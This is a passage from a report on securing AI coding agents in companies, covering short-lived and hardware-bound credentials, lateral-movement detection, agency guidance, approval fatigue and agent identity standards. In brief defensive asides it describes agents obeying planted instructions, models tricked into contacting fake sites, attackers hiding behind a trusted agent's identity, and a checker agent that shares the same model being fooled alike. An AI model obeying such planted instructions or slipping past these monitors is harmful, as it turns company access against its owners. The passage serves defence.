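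Schroder and Park list the added work and equipment. Each person may need up to two extra accounts, and some administrators need a second computer. Staff have to review existing permissions, assign every new device to a tier and test old software that expects wide access. Most employees would notice no difference. Somebody also has to keep checking for exceptions, because one forgotten group membership can reconnect two tiers.

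### Credentials that expire or can't be copied

The Australian Signals Directorate and its partner agencies recommend credentials that expire when a job ends, and a new credential for each high-impact action. A one-hour token would have been useless to UNC6426, which was exploring its victim's GitHub environment two days after the theft.

Expiry helps less against a fast attacker. Suppose a stolen token expires in an hour and the attacker's delay before using it is exponentially distributed with an average of 24 hours. The chance that the attacker uses it in time is 1 − e^(−1/24), or about 4%. For an automated attacker with an average delay of ten minutes, the chance is 1 − e^(−6), or 99.8%. An attacker who still controls the laptop may also be able to request a new token.

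A key that can't leave the laptop is harder to copy, however quickly an attacker acts. Santhanalakshmi Ganesan proposes a design called the Agent Authenticator, in which the laptop's security hardware creates a separate key for each service and never releases it. The user signs a mandate that lists which services the agent may use, what it may do there and for how long. Before the hardware signs a request, a program outside the agent checks it against the mandate. For risky actions, such as publishing a software package, the user also approves each one on a phone or other device.

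The service then issues a short-lived token that works only with the key. The program that launches the agent also takes the service's address from the live network connection, not from the model, so a model tricked into contacting a fake site has no key that works there.

With this design, the Nx malware would have found no reusable tokens on disk. Santhanalakshmi Ganesan rates that attack as "blocked", but this is a judgement from incident reports, because nobody has built the full system yet. Malware on the same laptop could still try to get a request signed. The authenticator signs only for programs it started itself, but an attacker with administrator rights can defeat that check. An agent that follows a planted instruction can also misuse anything the mandate allows. Services would have to accept the new keys, and for older services the design falls back on ordinary tokens held by a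 broker.

### Detecting an intruder who is already inside

Lateral movement is an intruder's movement from one machine to another inside a network. A typical detector learns which machines normally connect to each other and flags unusual connections. Larroche (2026) retested three widely cited research detectors in *On Fair and Realistic Performance Evaluations for Graph-Based Lateral Movement Detectors* and got much worse results than their developers had reported.

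The table shows average precision for two of them. Precision is the share of alerts that are correct, and the average covers settings from very cautious to very sensitive. One dataset comes from Los Alamos National Laboratory and the other from a simulated company network:

| Detector | Dataset | Originally reported | Larroche's result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Argus | Los Alamos | 32.27% | 0.09% |
| Argus | Simulated company | 80.74% | 3.36% |
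| Euler | Los Alamos | 5.23% | 0.02% |
| Euler | Simulated company | 8.8% | 0.51% |

The results for the simulated company count every kind of malicious connection. For lateral movement alone, Argus scored 0.01%.

The earlier tests were easier than detecting attacks in practice. On the Los Alamos data, the tests of both detectors included only logins that used NTLM, the login method the attackers in that data happened to use. A defender wouldn't know the attackers' method in advance. On the simulated network, some researchers counted every connection from a compromised machine as malicious, for a total of about 25,000. Larroche found 1,359 malicious connections, of which 249 were lateral movement.

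Lateral movement is hard to detect mainly because it is rare. Larroche's version of the Los Alamos data contains about 370 million events, and only 702 are malicious. A detector that caught all 702 and wrongly flagged 0.1% of the rest would raise about 370,000 false alarms in 58 days, or about 6,400 a day, which is more than any security team could investigate.

The low scores probably overstate how many intrusions would go unnoticed. An intrusion usually involves several movements, and an analyst who catches one can look for the others. Larroche also tested research prototypes, not commercial products, and the datasets date from 2015 and 2020. Still, Larroche concludes that detecting lateral movement remains an open problem, so a company shouldn't rely on detection as its main protection.

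AI agents could make detection harder. The six agencies warn that an attacker using a trusted agent's identity can look normal to a detector trained on normal behaviour. Alerts for a few serious events, such as the creation of a new cloud administrator, are likely to be more practical because these events are rare enough for somebody to check every case.

### What the six agencies recommend

The guidance that the Australian Signals Directorate and its partners published in May 2026 combines most of these measures:

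- Each agent should have its own identity and keys, and systems should refuse any agent that isn't on a register of approved ones.
- Agents should have the fewest permissions they need and shouldn't be able to change their own permissions.
- Companies should isolate high-risk agents, and isolated agents shouldn't be able to write to logs.
- A person should approve actions that have a high impact or are hard to reverse. The system's designers or operators should decide which actions these are, not the agent.
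- Companies should begin with limited access and autonomy, expand them gradually and be able to return to an earlier version.

The agencies also suggest asking whether a repetitive task is needed before giving it to an agent. Their guidance is expert advice and reports no tests of how well the measures work. Some measures may be weaker than they look. For example, the agencies recommend a second agent that checks new tasks against policy, but if both agents use the same model, one planted instruction might work on both.

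Their most restrictive advice is to use agents only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks. But agents already do much of the software work at leading firms, and source code is often sensitive. At the invented company, a harmful change to the code could reach the cloud account. A company that followed the advice literally would have to stop using agents for work it may already depend on them to do.

The guidance isn't entirely consistent on this point, since it also describes controls for high-impact and privileged actions. A more workable way to make coding less risky is to limit what the agent can do with the code. For instance, an agent could write a change, while a person reviews it and a separate account releases it. Some risk remains, because the reviewer might miss a well-hidden flaw.

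### Approval requests and lost time

Human approval is a good safeguard only if people read the requests. Suppose each of the 1,000 agents takes 2,000 actions a day and 1% of them need approval. Each engineer then gets 20 requests a day. If one request in 10,000 is harmful, each engineer will see one about every 500 working days, after approving nearly 10,000 harmless ones.

Across the company, that is still two harmful requests a day. If engineers refuse 90% of them, one gets through every five days. If they refuse only half because they have stopped reading carefully, one gets through every day. Santhanalakshmi Ganesan recognises this problem, known as approval fatigue, and says only user studies can show whether people would review the Agent Authenticator's requests carefully. Asking for approval only when an action is hard to undo would probably help, since engineers would have fewer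 requests to read.

Safeguards also take time from useful work. Suppose a measure lowers the yearly chance of losing the cloud account from 3% to 0.3%, and the loss would cost $50 million. The measure is worth 0.027 × $50 million = $1.35 million a year. If it takes each of 1,000 engineers five minutes a day over 220 working days, it uses about 18,300 hours a year. At $75 an hour, that costs roughly $1.4 million, so the company would about break even. Narrowing the build system's role could bring the same benefit at far lower cost, because it wouldn't interrupt the engineers every day.

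People may also work around a safeguard that annoys them. An engineer who waits too long for a broker's approval might save a personal token in a settings file, which restores the link the company tried to remove. A slightly weaker control that everyone uses may therefore protect the company better than a strict one that people avoid.

### Do agents need identities and standards of their own?

The agencies argue that AI systems are IT systems, so companies should secure them within their existing security frameworks. Methods for identifying ordinary software are already quite useful here. Under the SPIFFE standard, for example, a company's identity service checks properties of a running program, such as which account it runs under, before giving it a short-lived certificate. Otsuka and colleagues report that the company Block uses SPIFFE together with OAuth and a related set of draft standards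 in production.

But Otsuka and colleagues don't think extending existing systems will be enough. An agent can respond differently to the same input, anyone with its files can run many copies, and it may keep no memory between jobs. They assessed ten standards, regulations and guidelines and rated only SPIFFE, with the related drafts, as ready for production. Even SPIFFE covers identity but not permissions. They also object that current methods verify the program an agent runs in but not what the agent will do next.

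That last objection applies to people as well. A login identifies an employee but doesn't show whether they will behave honestly, so companies use permissions and monitoring. A stronger reason for new standards is that agents can be copied. If 100 copies of an agent share one identity, an investigator can't tell from the logs which copy deleted a file. Another is that no standard exists for verifying a whole chain of handovers between agents.

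In the best-documented intrusions, however, the attackers relied on long-lived tokens and overly broad roles. Avoiding both is already established advice, so most companies can reduce their risk a lot without waiting for a new standard. The two positions also overlap, since the agencies want every agent to have a distinct identity, and Santhanalakshmi Ganesan designed the Agent Authenticator to work through existing standards such as OAuth.

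US standards work was still at an early stage in late 2026. The National Cybersecurity Center of Excellence (NCCoE), part of the US standards institute NIST, opened the discussion in February. In *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (2026), it asked what counts as strong authentication for an agent and whether an agent's identity should be tied to particular hardware. Identiverse's *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity*, a conference session description, reports more than 600 formal responses and mentions a planned demonstration project.

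By mid-November, the NCCoE had released a summary of the comments but not a draft project description, according to its page *Software and SI Agent Identity and Authorization*. (The page uses "SI", for "Super Intelligence", in place of "AI".) NIST has also begun a series of blog posts on the subject. The second, *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems* by Booth (2026), appeared in October.

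Guidance on tokens in general is further along. In September, NIST (2026) finalised guidelines on protecting them from misuse. Jadhav (2026) reports in *NIST and CISA finalize token security guidance for federal cloud systems* that the guidelines cover how federal agencies and cloud providers should issue, verify and revoke tokens.

The Internet Engineering Task Force, which writes many of the internet's technical standards, is working on a broader model for agent identity. In April, Otsuka and colleagues found that the security section of the draft, then a proposal from individual contributors, still read "TODO Security". By November, one of the organisation's working groups had adopted the draft, but it remained unfinished.
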